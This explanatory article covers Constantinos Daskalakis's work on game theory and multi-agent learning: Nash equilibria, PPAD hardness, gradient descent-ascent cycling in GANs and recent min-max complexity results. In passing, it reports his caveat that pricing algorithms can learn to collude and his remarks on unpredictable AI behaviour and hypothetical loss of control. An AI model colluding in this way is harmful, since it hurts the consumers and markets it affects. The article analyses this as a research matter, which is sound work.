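# Constantinos Daskalakis on game theory and multi-agent AI systems

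## What does Daskalakis say game theory has to do with AI systems?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Constantinos Daskalakis, a theoretical computer scientist at MIT, argues that AI researchers need it because AI systems increasingly learn and act alongside one another. Much of the recent progress in AI came from training one system to improve a single number a little at a time. When several systems with different goals learn together, there is no single number to improve. Daskalakis writes in *Equilibrium Complexity and Deep Learning*, the abstract of a talk at Columbia University, that the goal is then to find an equilibrium. This is roughly a combination of choices in which no party would gain by changing its own choice. He writes that "gradient-descent based methods fail to find equilibria" in this setting,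 although they are behind nearly all of the single-system successes.

Daskalakis became known for his work on equilibria well before he turned to neural networks. In 2006, as a graduate student at Berkeley, he proved with Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou that computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general. In 2018 he won the Nevanlinna Prize, then the main international award for the mathematics of computing. He also works on auction design, and he co-founded Archimedes, an AI research centre in Athens, where he is chief scientist.

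### The vocabulary

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates most of the terms. It is a game because each of two players picks a strategy, and what each gets depends on both picks. A win scores 1, a defeat −1 and a tie 0. This score is the player's utility, which the player tries to maximize. Machine-learning researchers usually talk instead about minimizing a loss, which is the utility with its sign reversed. The game is zero-sum because whatever one player gains, the other loses.

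A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. In symbols, the strategies x* form a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy xᵢ,

uᵢ(xᵢ*, x₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ*)

where uᵢ is player i's utility and x₋ᵢ* stands for what everybody else is doing. If both players have to commit to a single action, which game theorists call a pure strategy, rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium. Whoever is not winning would rather have picked something else. But the players can also use mixed strategies, picking among the actions at random with fixed probabilities. If both play each action a third of the time, then every possible reply earns 0 on average and nobody has a reason to switch. Shift the odds and the equilibrium disappears: against someone who plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, always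 playing paper earns ½ − ¼ = ¼ per round.

Gradient descent is the method that Daskalakis has in mind when he talks about single-agent learning. A neural network has a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, and a loss ℓ(θ) that measures how badly it does its job. The gradient ∇ℓ(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the training program takes a small step of size η the other way, and repeats:

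θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(θ)

In *How to train deep neural nets to be strategic*, a 2023 talk at Harvard, Daskalakis gives two reasons why gradient descent works for a single network. Mathematicians have proved that it efficiently reaches a local minimum, a point that no small step improves, even when the loss is a complicated surface with many valleys. Practitioners have also found that local minima are usually good enough. With several players, each runs gradient descent on its own loss, but every step one player takes also changes the surface that the others are descending. Daskalakis says that in practice gradient descent against gradient descent is "cyclic or chaotic", and that engineers have to work hard to get a good solution out of it.

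Much of the argument depends on the last distinction, between concave and non-concave utility. A function is concave if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes above the graph. Such a function can't have two separate peaks with a dip between them. *ALT Highlights*, Bhatia and Rashtchian's write-up of a 2021 keynote by Daskalakis and an interview with him, gives the example of a firm that buys a quantity x of raw material at a price y set by another party. The firm's utility is g(x) − xy, where g(x) is its revenue. If returns diminish, so that each extra unit brings in less than the one before, g is concave, and so is the firm's utility. Suppose revenue is 10√x and the price is 1. The firm does best at x = 25. At 16 a small increase helps, and at 36 a small decrease does. If the price rises to 2, the best quantity drops to 6.25, but there is still only one peak, and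 small improving steps lead to it.

When the player sets the parameters of a neural network, utility is almost never concave. Suppose a network does its job well, and two of its internal units are swapped along with all their connections. The list of parameters changes, but the network computes the same thing and earns the same utility. If utility were concave, the setting halfway between the two lists would have to be at least as good. But the two units are identical at that setting, so the network has usually lost whatever their differences contributed.

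Concavity matters because the classical existence theorems depend on it. Gérard Debreu in 1952 and Ben Rosen in 1965 showed that a Nash equilibrium exists if each player's utility is continuous and is concave in that player's own strategy, and if the set of available strategies is convex and compact (it has no gaps or dents, includes its edges, and does not extend to infinity). John Nash's 1950 theorem, that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, covers games that meet these conditions. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player's average score is a straight-line function of that player's own probabilities when the opponent's are fixed, and a straight line counts as concave. These theorems do not cover a player who chooses network parameters.

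### The claim in his talks

Daskalakis has made versions of this argument for years, but his emphasis has changed. His lecture at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, where prize-winning mathematicians and computer scientists speak to young researchers, was mostly a history. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Computational Complexity* outlines the lecture, which began with John von Neumann's work on two-player zero-sum games, continued through Daskalakis's own intractability results, and ended with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two networks train against each other. Machine learning appeared there as a modern application of an old subject.

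By his 2021 keynote at the learning-theory conference ALT, AI had become Daskalakis's reason for studying equilibrium computation. He told Bhatia and Rashtchian that he had first studied it for its uses in economics and its links to other mathematics, and that non-concave utilities became "increasingly relevant" as machine learning moved towards several agents. Deep learning had succeeded mostly with one agent, he said, and repeating that success with many was the next frontier. The talk was about how hard that is even for two players in a zero-sum game. He still called the result positive, reasoning that if data, computing power and a general-purpose method won't suffice, multi-agent learning will need people who understand the particular problem and can build that understanding into the system. Bhatia and Rashtchian give two examples. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, combined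 neural networks with a tree search over future moves. The poker program Libratus approximated an equilibrium with a method that game theorists had developed for games with hidden cards.

The Harvard talk two years later has the fullest statement of the case. After a survey of multi-agent applications, from GANs and autonomous driving to automated design of economic policy, Daskalakis gives five caveats:

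1. Strategic behaviour does not emerge from standard training.
2. An adversary can manipulate a model whose developers trained it naively.
3. Training that ignores the presence of other agents can have bad results, such as pricing algorithms that learn to collude.
4. Gradient descent, the workhorse of deep learning, struggles when there are several agents.
5. Game theory itself breaks down, because a Nash equilibrium (and some other kinds of equilibrium) may not exist.

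These points have different kinds of support. The fifth rests on mathematics, and the fourth on the experience of people who train such systems, for which he then offers a theoretical explanation. The first is the most likely to be outdated, because he illustrated it with ChatGPT as it stood in 2023. According to the summary of his September 2026 interview with the Athens-Macedonian News Agency by Ζαφειροπούλου (2026), in *Κωνσταντίνος Δασκαλάκης*, he now holds that AI agents can develop complex strategy, having learned from texts that include Sun Tzu and Machiavelli. That is hard to reconcile with the first point, a caveat, as he worded it. Perhaps "strategic" meant something narrower in 2023, such as playing well against a particular opponent who is also adapting, and in that sense the caveat could still hold.

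Daskalakis words two of the caveats differently in another version of the talk, *Game Theory & Machine Learning*. There he says only that game theory "may break", which is more accurate, because the theorems of Debreu and Rosen give sufficient conditions for an equilibrium, and a game that violates them can still have one. The third caveat becomes a warning about combining agents that learned in isolation, which seems to merge two problems. The pricing programs in his example learned while competing with each other, each tracking its own profits, so the Harvard wording fits them better.

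In both versions he draws a "philosophical corollary", which he marks as his own debatable opinion: it is not clear how to extend the single-agent recipe to multiple agents. That recipe, behind the slogan "Scale is all you need", is to train bigger networks on more data with gradient descent. The corollary is separate from the theorems, so one can accept every proof and still think that scale will work in practice, because the games engineers care about may be easier than the hardest ones.

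His later talks make similar points. At the learning-theory conference COLT in July 2024, he added a practical worry about equilibria that do exist. When players have infinitely many strategies, Daskalakis notes in *New Connections Between Online Learning and Game Theory*, an equilibrium may require a player to randomise over infinitely many of them, and such a strategy is hard to compute or carry out. A year later he spoke on "Nash Equilibrium in the era of Deep Learning" at Nash 75, a conference for the concept's seventy-fifth anniversary. Maison Française d'Oxford's *Recordings of the Nash 75 @Oxford lectures are now available on our YouTube channel* dates the conference to 2–4 July 2025. In his abstract, he acknowledges impressive successes but describes progress as slower than elsewhere in AI. The abstract ends with an experiment in which people and language models together build game-theoretic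 models of the dilemmas in *Romeo and Juliet*.

Daskalakis also varies in how strongly he states the central claim. In the Columbia abstract, gradient methods "fail"; in *Equilibrium Computation and Machine Learning*, his abstract for a guest lecture, they "commonly fail". In the description of his autumn 2025 course, MIT CSAIL's *6.S890 Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2025), they are "less successful", and learning commonly leads to shifting "and even chaotic" behaviour. The same description credits a combination of game theory and learning with human-level or superhuman play in Go, poker, Diplomacy and Stratego. The milder versions of the claim are easier to defend, because gradient descent does sometimes find an equilibrium, though he has grounds to deny that anyone can count on it. By the 2026 interview he was speaking about AI risk more broadly, and in TyposThes' *Κωνσταντίνος Δασκαλάκης*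 (2026) he calls unpredictable behaviour a real danger already and loss of control a hypothetical one.

### Training, predicting and making the rules

Daskalakis runs together several uses of game theory that are worth separating, because a missing equilibrium causes a different sort of trouble in each.

Most of Daskalakis's talks are about training. An engineer who builds a GAN owns both networks and only cares that one of them produces good images. Equilibrium is then a target for the computation, and he asks which targets are "meaningful and practically attainable". At ALT he said that he wanted one that always exists, so that a practitioner could always reasonably aim for it. If the usual target does not exist or cannot be reached in practice, the engineer can aim for something weaker, change the method, build in more knowledge of the problem, or stop when the images look good. Working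 around the problem takes engineering effort, possibly a lot.

Someone predicting what other people's systems will do has fewer options. An economist studying a market full of pricing programs can't choose how they learn, and uses equilibrium to forecast where they will settle. Daskalakis's central warning is that such a stable outcome may not exist, or may exist and never be reached. But a forecaster doesn't strictly need an equilibrium. It may be enough if the programs cycle in a regular way, or if their average behaviour settles down while individual prices keep moving.

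Rule-makers, such as auction houses, trading platforms and regulators, choose the game, so they can try to choose one whose equilibria exist and are easy to find. Daskalakis's research on auctions is an example of this kind of design, as is the automated policy design on his list of applications. But this is the least developed topic in the talks. None of the five caveats comes with advice for rule-makers, although collusion between pricing programs is plainly a problem for them.

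Evidence from one use doesn't automatically apply to another. If a GAN cycles during training, that is good evidence that the engineer needs a better method. It is much weaker evidence about whether two shops' pricing programs will ever settle on a price, because each program chooses a single number and may learn in quite a different way.

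## Why might interacting agents never reach an equilibrium?

Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium gives no practical way to find one. It relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology that any continuous map from a solid ball or cube into itself leaves at least one point in place. Nash defined a map on combinations of mixed strategies that shifts each player's probabilities towards actions that would earn more than the player's current strategy. If the map leaves a combination in place, no player can earn more by switching, so that combination is an equilibrium. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such a combination exists but doesn't show where it is.

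Game theorists spent decades devising algorithms to find a Nash equilibrium. Some were very slow, and nobody could show that any ran in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the game's size. In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, the full version of their 2006 paper, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) asked whether the reliance of Nash's existence proof on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem was inherent. They proved that it was. Finding an equilibrium is as hard as finding a Brouwer fixed point, and both are as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of search problems.

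### The path problem

Every problem in PPAD can be efficiently reduced to one puzzle about a directed graph. The graph has 2ⁿ nodes, each with at most one arrow coming in and one going out. It is too big to write down, but two short programs describe it. Given any node, one program returns the next node and the other returns the previous one. One known node has an arrow out and none in, so a path starts there. The task is to find another end of a path. One must exist, because the graph is finite and the path can't loop back without giving some node one incoming arrow too many.

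The obvious method, following the arrows, can be far too slow. For n = 100 there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ nodes. If the path runs through nearly all of them, a computer that takes a billion steps a second will need about 4 × 10¹³ years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. A fast algorithm would have to study the two programs to skip ahead along the path, and nobody knows how to do that in general.

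In a penalty kick, the kicker picks a probability of shooting right and the goalkeeper picks a probability of diving left. Each combination is a point in a square. We can cut the square into tiny triangles and colour each corner red, yellow or blue according to the direction in which Nash's map pushes it. If a triangle has all three colours, the map pushes its corners in conflicting directions. Since the map is continuous, it can barely be moving them, so there is a near-equilibrium there. We can call a side with one red and one yellow end a door. A three-coloured triangle has one door, and every other triangle has two or none. A small extension of the grid ensures that the square has only one door on its outer edge. A path that enters through this door has only one way to continue from each triangle and can only end in a three-coloured one, so finding an equilibrium is a path problem.

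To prove hardness, Daskalakis and his co-authors do the reverse and turn any path problem into a game. They first convert the path into a continuous map on a cube, with fixed points only at the path's ends. They then build a game that calculates this map. Its players choose between "stop" and "go", and each player's probability of going represents a number. To multiply two players' probabilities X and Y, for instance, the game includes a player z, whose probability Z should equal XY, and a helper w. The helper earns XY for stopping and Z for going, while z earns more by doing the opposite of w. If Z were above XY, w would go, so z would stop and Z would be 0. If Z were below XY, w would stop, so z would go and Z would be 1. Both cases are contradictions, so Z = XY in equilibrium.

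This produces a game with many players, which a further construction reduces to a game with only a few. In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2005) first covered games with four or more players, and they soon extended the result to three. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then noticed that the construction only has to multiply variables by constants, not by each other. This let them reduce the number of players to two, which surprised people in the field because two-player equilibria are mathematically simpler.

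### From computation to prediction

Daskalakis used the difficulty of computing equilibria to draw a conclusion about how agents behave. Suppose that agents of some kind always reached equilibrium within a modest number of rounds, whatever the game, and that each needed only modest computing power to choose its next move. Then anyone could find equilibria quickly by simulating those agents. So if no fast algorithm for finding equilibria exists, any agents with modest computing power must fail to reach equilibrium in a reasonable time in some games. Jackson summarises the argument in *The Work of Constantinos Daskalakis*, an essay for Daskalakis's 2018 prize, by saying that agents "cannot perform intractable computations". The prize citation from the International Mathematical Union is more cautious and refers only to "important questions" about Nash equilibria as predicted outcomes.

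Daskalakis explained the consequences in an interview with the mathematics magazine Plus (Freiberger, 2018, *Elusive equilibria*). An analyst who relies on Nash equilibrium may be unable to calculate it. Worse, if the equilibrium is intractable, "all bets are off" about whether the agents will reach it. He had two recommendations for designers of systems such as road networks and online markets. They can choose rules with enough mathematical structure that agents reach equilibrium easily, and make sure that the equilibrium serves their purpose. Or they can stop aiming for equilibrium and try to achieve their purpose even while behaviour keeps changing.

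In the simplest models of road traffic, one of Daskalakis's examples, the structure of the game leads drivers to an equilibrium. A driver who switches to a faster route also lowers a single quantity that depends on everyone's routes. That quantity can't fall forever, so the switching eventually stops, though in bad cases it may take very long. Game theorists call games with such a quantity potential games. The 2006 theorem is less of a concern for a designer who can keep a system close to a potential game.

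The hardness of computing equilibria shows only that agents in some games will not reach an equilibrium quickly. In the interview, Daskalakis also describes systems that wander "without ever being drawn to a stable state". That may well happen, but it does not follow from hardness alone, because a process could take exponentially many steps and still reach an equilibrium.

### Which games are hard?

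The theorem depends on the assumption that PPAD differs from P, the class of problems that have polynomial-time algorithms. As of December 2026, nobody has proved this. A proof would also settle the P versus NP question, so it is unlikely to be easy. But the evidence for the assumption has become stronger since 2006. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) lists results that derive the hardness of PPAD from cryptographic assumptions, including the difficulty of certain lattice problems. A fast algorithm for finding equilibria would therefore break several things that cryptographers believe to be secure.

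Some of these results also address a second worry, that the theorem is about the worst case and the hard games might be ones nobody would ever play. Several of the cryptographic constructions give problems that are hard on average, although the average is over instances that cryptographers built for the purpose. Hardness in games that people already cared about is stronger evidence, and there are some examples. Slides for a Daskalakis lecture posted by Fondation Hadamard (2017) list equilibria in certain markets, in almost zero-sum games, and in anonymous games, where a player cares how many others choose each action but not which others. *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* (2026) adds a version of a classic model of conflict, in which five players divide limited budgets among battlefields and the highest bidder wins each one.

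There is also good evidence that interacting agents can reach an equilibrium in many games. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) studies when simple rules for adjusting actions lead players to a pure equilibrium, one without randomisation. With three or more players, apart from some of the smallest games, no simple rule succeeds in every game that has a pure equilibrium. But when there are many players with few actions each, a rule in which players sometimes repeat their last action and otherwise switch to the best reply succeeds in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one. This result describes games drawn at random. Real markets and auctions have structure that could make equilibrium easier or harder to reach. The worst-case theorem is therefore a reason to check whether a particular system reaches equilibrium, but it doesn't show that the system will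 fail to.

Finite two-player zero-sum games are an exception. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds their equilibria in polynomial time, and several learning methods also reach them. Zero-sum games with three players are as hard as general games with two, because any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if a passive third player receives whatever makes the payoffs add up to zero. The guarantee also does not extend to non-concave zero-sum games, where even a local Nash equilibrium can be hard to compute.

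### Rough equilibria

A forecaster rarely needs an exact equilibrium. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, an ε-approximate equilibrium is one in which no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. In 2003 Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found a way to compute these in two-player games with n actions each. If actions are drawn at random from each player's equilibrium strategy, a number of draws proportional to log n/ε² is enough to imitate that strategy closely. There must therefore be an approximate equilibrium in which each player mixes evenly over a short list of actions, possibly with repeats. The algorithm tries all such lists. For a fixed ε, this takes about n^(log n) steps, leaving out constants, which computer scientists call quasi-polynomial time. For n = 1,024, using base-2 logarithms, that is 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far fewer than the 2¹⁰²⁴ of a fully exponential search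 but still too many to be practical.

Aviad Rubinstein showed in 2016 why this is difficult to beat. If the path problem takes roughly exponential time, then for some fixed tolerance ε, every algorithm needs about n^(log n) steps. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) states this result and uses it to argue that certain problems facing reinforcement learners have no polynomial-time solution. Rubinstein's theorem does not rule out fast algorithms with a looser tolerance. The best one for two players currently guarantees a tolerance of about 0.31, according to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026). That is a weak prediction, since a player could be earning 0.5 when 0.8 was available. A fast algorithm with a tolerance of 0.05 may still be found. Deng and colleagues also prove, under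 Rubinstein's assumption, that for any tolerance below 1 there is some fixed number of players at which polynomial time is not enough, even if the prediction is allowed to be wrong about a fixed fraction of them.

Rubinstein's assumption is known as PPAD-ETH, after the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a similar conjecture about a famous logic problem. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic that refuted ETH in autumn 2026. These algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential, and Deng and colleagues point out that PPAD-ETH in its original form already allows for savings of that size. Rubinstein's result therefore survives, but it rests on a conjecture that could also be refuted, as ETH was after researchers had built on it for decades.

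One line of work avoids such conjectures by measuring how much players must communicate to reach an equilibrium. Players who know only their own payoffs have to learn about each other's, if only by watching one another's moves. Yakov Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that in some games with many players, each with two actions, reaching even an approximate equilibrium requires an amount of communication exponential in the number of players. An article in Communications of the ACM describes the lesson as a limit on inferring other players' motives from what they do. Babichenko and Rubinstein's result may be more useful for Daskalakis's purposes because it would hold even if PPAD problems turned out to be easy to solve, though it too concerns the worst case.

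In experiments, people approach equilibrium in some games but not in others. In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 guessing game, players picked numbers from 0 to 100, and whoever was closest to two-thirds of the average won. The equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. First guesses averaged in the thirties, then fell towards 0 as groups repeated the game. But Timothy Cason, Daniel Friedman and Ed Hopkins reported in 2014 that people playing some versions of rock-paper-scissors kept cycling. A computer can solve games this small instantly, so computational hardness can't explain the cycling. The way players adjust to each other can keep them from settling even when the equilibrium is easy to find.

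### Getting there eventually

Economists have traditionally answered the hardness results by saying that players will eventually reach an equilibrium. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) tested this claim with no limit on time. They considered all continuous rules that determine the players' next mixed strategies from their current ones, without randomness or memory of earlier rounds. They found a two-player game, with three actions each, for which no such rule converges to the Nash equilibria under their definition of convergence.

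The proof compares the shape of the game's set of equilibria with the shape of its strategy space. The game has infinitely many equilibria, and they form a closed loop inside a four-dimensional space that has no holes. If play from every starting point ended up on the loop, and only there, the loop and the space would have to match in a topological measure that detects holes. They don't match, so some starting points must lead elsewhere.

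The 2022 result depends heavily on its definition of reaching equilibrium. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out that the trivial rule of picking one equilibrium and heading straight for it reaches equilibrium from every start in every game. The rule fails the 2022 test because that test also includes the effect of tiny disturbances. In the loop game, small nudges could carry the players along the loop and off it, and the rule would then bring them back through states that are not equilibria. This could happen repeatedly. The game is also degenerate, meaning that its infinite set of equilibria depends on exact coincidences among the payoffs, and almost all games have no such coincidences.

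Milionis and colleagues had extended their theorem to approximate equilibria with ε up to about 0.09, and to a range of games near the original. This is a weaker answer to the charge of degeneracy than it appears, because they themselves show that heading straight for an equilibrium works in nondegenerate games. The extension rules out a process whose recurring states are exactly the approximate equilibria. They also acknowledge that some processes with randomness can converge almost certainly to approximate equilibria, though convergence may take impractically long.

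The head-straight-for-it rule is flawed as a model of learning because the players must already know the equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues prove that even one step of the rule can't be computed quickly unless PPAD equals P. Such a step would give a line pointing at an equilibrium, and they show how to search a line for equilibria in polynomial time. They conjecture that, more generally, if any rule leads to equilibrium in every game and each of its steps is easy to compute, then PPAD equals P. This goes well beyond the 2006 argument because it allows exponentially many steps. If the conjecture is right and PPAD is hard, then for any rule with easily computed steps, there are games and starting points from which the players never reach equilibrium. The conjecture remains unproved, and they give reasons to think that the usual style of proof won't work. Still, after more than seventy years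 of trying, nobody has found a rule that would refute it.

Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras propose predicting the long-run behaviour of the dynamics instead of an equilibrium. They rely on a theorem of the mathematician Charles Conley, who proved that dynamics of this kind eventually approach their chain recurrent states. A state is chain recurrent if the system can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. These states include every equilibrium at which the players would stay put and every state on a repeating cycle. Unlike Nash equilibria, they always describe where play ends up. Milionis and colleagues now prefer a coarser version, because a slight change in the rules of adjustment can abruptly alter the set of chain recurrent states, and models of behaviour are never exact.

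The forecast depends on how the players learn, which an analyst may not know, and it can be very vague. In a standard model called replicator dynamics, players shift probability towards actions that are doing better than average. In rock-paper-scissors, play under this rule keeps returning close to where it began and doesn't settle. Every combination of strategies is then chain recurrent, so the forecast is correct but rules nothing out. Average play over time is more informative here, since it approaches one-third for each action.

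## What changes when the players are neural networks?

The fast methods for solving two-player zero-sum games lose their guarantees when the strategies are the parameters of neural networks, because the players' utilities are then almost never concave. Much of Daskalakis's work since 2018 has been about what, if anything, can replace those guarantees.

### GANs as games

His usual example is the generative adversarial network, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. The generator, a network with parameters x, turns random numbers into images. The discriminator, a network with parameters y, gives each image a score. In the Wasserstein GAN, the version that Daskalakis writes out in his Harvard slides, the two networks compete over

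f(x, y) = (average score of real images) − (average score of generated images)

The discriminator's training raises f and the generator's training lowers it, so the game is zero-sum. If the discriminator could represent every scoring rule that does not change too abruptly between similar images, the highest f it could reach would equal a standard measure of the distance between the real and generated images, and the generator would be minimising that distance. In practice the discriminator can represent only some of these rules, so the highest f it can reach only roughly matches the distance.

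### A game without an equilibrium

Without concavity, a game may have no pure equilibrium. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives a small example in which one player chooses x between 0 and 1 to minimise f(x, y) = (x − y)², while the other chooses y from the same range to maximise it. If x and y differ, the minimiser gains by matching y. If they are equal, the maximiser gains by moving away. One player can always gain by switching, so there is no pure equilibrium. This happens because the maximiser's utility curves upward in y, which makes it convex rather than concave.

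Randomising solves the problem here. If the maximiser plays 0 or 1 with equal chance, a minimiser who plays x loses ½x² + ½(1 − x)² on average, which is smallest at x = ½, where it equals ¼. Against x = ½, the maximiser earns ¼ by playing 0 or 1 and less by playing anything in between, so neither player gains by switching. But a mixed strategy for a GAN would be a random choice among whole networks, possibly infinitely many of them.

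Daskalakis and his co-authors therefore study a weaker target, the local Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain ε or more by moving a distance of at most δ. Such a pair always exists when δ < √(2ε/L), where L limits how fast the slope of f can change. The proof applies Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to a single step of gradient descent-ascent, cutting short any move that would leave the permitted region. At a fixed point, neither player has a slope to follow within the region, so a move of length δ can gain at most Lδ²/2, which is less than ε under the condition on δ.

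This test is very weak. In the game above, L is 4, so with ε = 0.01 the test covers moves of up to about 0.07. The point (½, ½) passes because the maximiser can gain at most 0.005 from such a small move. But the maximiser gets 0 there, the lowest payoff in the game, and could get ¼ by moving to either end.

Gradient descent-ascent can even lead players to such a point. If they start at (0.5, 0.6) with a step size of 0.1, both numbers rise by 0.02 per step, so the minimiser's x stays 0.1 behind the maximiser's y. After 20 steps y reaches the edge at 1, x catches up, and both players stay at (1, 1). The maximiser is again earning 0 and could earn 1 by switching to 0. So training can settle down without having found a Nash equilibrium.

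### Going round in circles

Training can also fail to settle when an equilibrium does exist. Imagine a GAN in which every real "image" is the number 0, the generator always outputs its one parameter x, and the discriminator gives a number s the score −ys. Then f(x, y) = xy. The equilibrium is (0, 0), where the generator copies the data perfectly and the discriminator scores everything alike. Simultaneous gradient descent-ascent updates the players by

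x ← x − ηy,  y ← y + ηx

From (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the players move to (1, 0.1), then to (0.99, 0.2), and continue to spiral outward. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η² = 1.01, so after 1,000 steps the players are about 145 times as far away as they started. With a smaller η, they still spiral outward, but more slowly.

Averaging play over time works in rock-paper-scissors but is less useful for GANs. The engineer wants one good generator, and averaging the parameters of several generators may produce a bad one.

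In *Training GANs with Optimism* (2018), Daskalakis, Andrew Ilyas, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Haoyang Zeng proposed a small change to the update. If gₜ is the minimiser's current slope and gₜ₋₁ the previous one, the optimistic rule is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 2ηgₜ + ηgₜ₋₁

and the maximiser uses the same rule with the signs reversed. Each player thus acts as if the slope will change again by as much as it just did. In the xy game, with an ordinary first step, the second step now lands on (0.98, 0.2) instead of (0.99, 0.2). That slight inward correction is enough to turn the spiral around. After 1,000 steps the distance from equilibrium has shrunk from 1 to about 0.006.

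They proved that the players' current strategies, not just their averages, approach equilibrium in such games, where f is linear in each player's strategy when the other's is fixed. They also tested the method on real GANs. In generating DNA sequences, it came closer to the true distribution than variants of ordinary gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, an optimistic version of the popular training method Adam improved a standard score for image quality. The proof covers neither experiment, and Communications of the ACM quotes Daskalakis as saying "We have little idea what is happening" about how his GAN methods behave in such cases.

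### Why two players are harder than one

A better update rule can't remove all of the difficulty. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a local equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which makes it exactly as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Their other main result needs no unproved assumption and applies to any method that, like gradient descent, gets information about f only by querying its value and slope at chosen points. In the worst case, such a method needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of 1/ε, L, the number of parameters, and the steepness of f. With one player, gradient descent finds a local minimum in a number of queries proportional to L/ε, regardless of the number of parameters.

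When a single player minimises a loss, each improvement is progress, as with the drivers' route changes in a potential game, and the current loss limits how much of the path is left. With two players, the improvements can cancel out. In the (x − y)² game, suppose play starts at (0, 0). The maximiser moves to (0, 1), the minimiser to (1, 1), the maximiser to (1, 0), and the minimiser back to (0, 0). Every move helped the player who made it, but f went 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Even if such a path ends, the values of f along it may not show how far away the end is. The hardness proof uses a hidden, exponentially long path of this kind, so queries reveal very little about where it ends.

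The query bound is exponential in a power of the smallest of three quantities: the number of parameters, √(L/ε), and the steepness divided by ε. If the tolerance ε is loose and f curves gently, adding parameters eventually stops raising the bound, so the theorem doesn't imply that bigger networks must be harder to train against each other.

### Closing a gap in the proof

A more serious problem, for five years, was that the theorem did not cover GANs. The 2020 proof links the players' choices, allowing only combinations in which x and y are close together, but a generator's parameters don't limit a discriminator's in this way. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* that with linked choices, the bound holds even if the maximiser's utility is concave, whereas that case needs only polynomially many queries when the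 players choose freely. Daskalakis's Harvard slides mention joint constraints when describing the setting, but state the theorem simply for two-player zero-sum games. Using the theorem to explain why GANs are hard to train was still an extrapolation.

In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem is still PPAD-hard when each player chooses freely from a box. Hardness proofs for general games often reward one player for imitating the other. That fails in a zero-sum game, because any reward one player gets for being close is a loss to the other, who then has a reason to move away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead build a game around a logic circuit. Each point in the circuit has two lists of numbers, one per player, and represents a 1 if the lists are far apart and a 0 if they are close. Any local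 equilibrium of this game solves one of two PPAD-hard problems. If every gate works, the equilibrium solves a puzzle about the circuit. Otherwise, the players' numbers are close somewhere they should be far apart, and those numbers solve a second problem built into the game.

The paper on queries, which followed in May, shows that the exponential query bound still holds under free choice, even for an algorithm with unlimited computing time between queries. In June two teams independently proved hardness for quadratic functions, whose most complicated terms are squares and products of two variables. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves it even for functions in which each variable appears in at most three terms. The two worked examples above are also quadratic. Many variables with simple interactions are therefore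 enough to make the problem hard, even without the elaborate functions that neural networks compute.

The other team, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, also found the same hardness in games without neural networks (*The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, 2026). When two teams of two compete, as in bridge, and teammates share a goal but cannot fully coordinate, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. With one player on each side, it takes only polynomial time. The hardness result requires an error tolerance that shrinks as the game grows, and the case of a fixed tolerance remains open.

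The obstacle is mild when there are very few variables. In *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) show that when each player chooses a single number, any deterministic method needs a number of queries at least proportional to 1/√ε, where ε is the tolerance. Tightening the tolerance from a hundredth to a millionth multiplies this lower bound by 100, which a computer can easily handle. Their hardness result, for a class of problems inside PPAD, matters mainly to someone who wants very many correct digits.

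### What to aim for instead

Daskalakis (2022) argues for changing game theory itself in *Non-Concave Games*, an essay for a Nobel symposium on the subject's centenary. He argues that concavity is mathematically convenient but too restrictive, for the same reason that it is too restrictive when a single agent optimises. Brandt and Tardos introduce the essay in *Computer Science*, in the symposium volume, and describe its proposal as a class of "differentiable games" with local Nash equilibrium as the solution concept.

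The proposal is more useful to engineers than to forecasters. Local equilibria always exist because the definition is so weak, and a player who considers changes slightly larger than δ may immediately switch strategy. An engineer might still accept one, as engineers accept local minima when they train a single network. But their confidence in local minima comes from experience, and there is no comparable body of evidence for local equilibria. Daskalakis has also worked on randomised targets, and *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) shows how to compute some of them.

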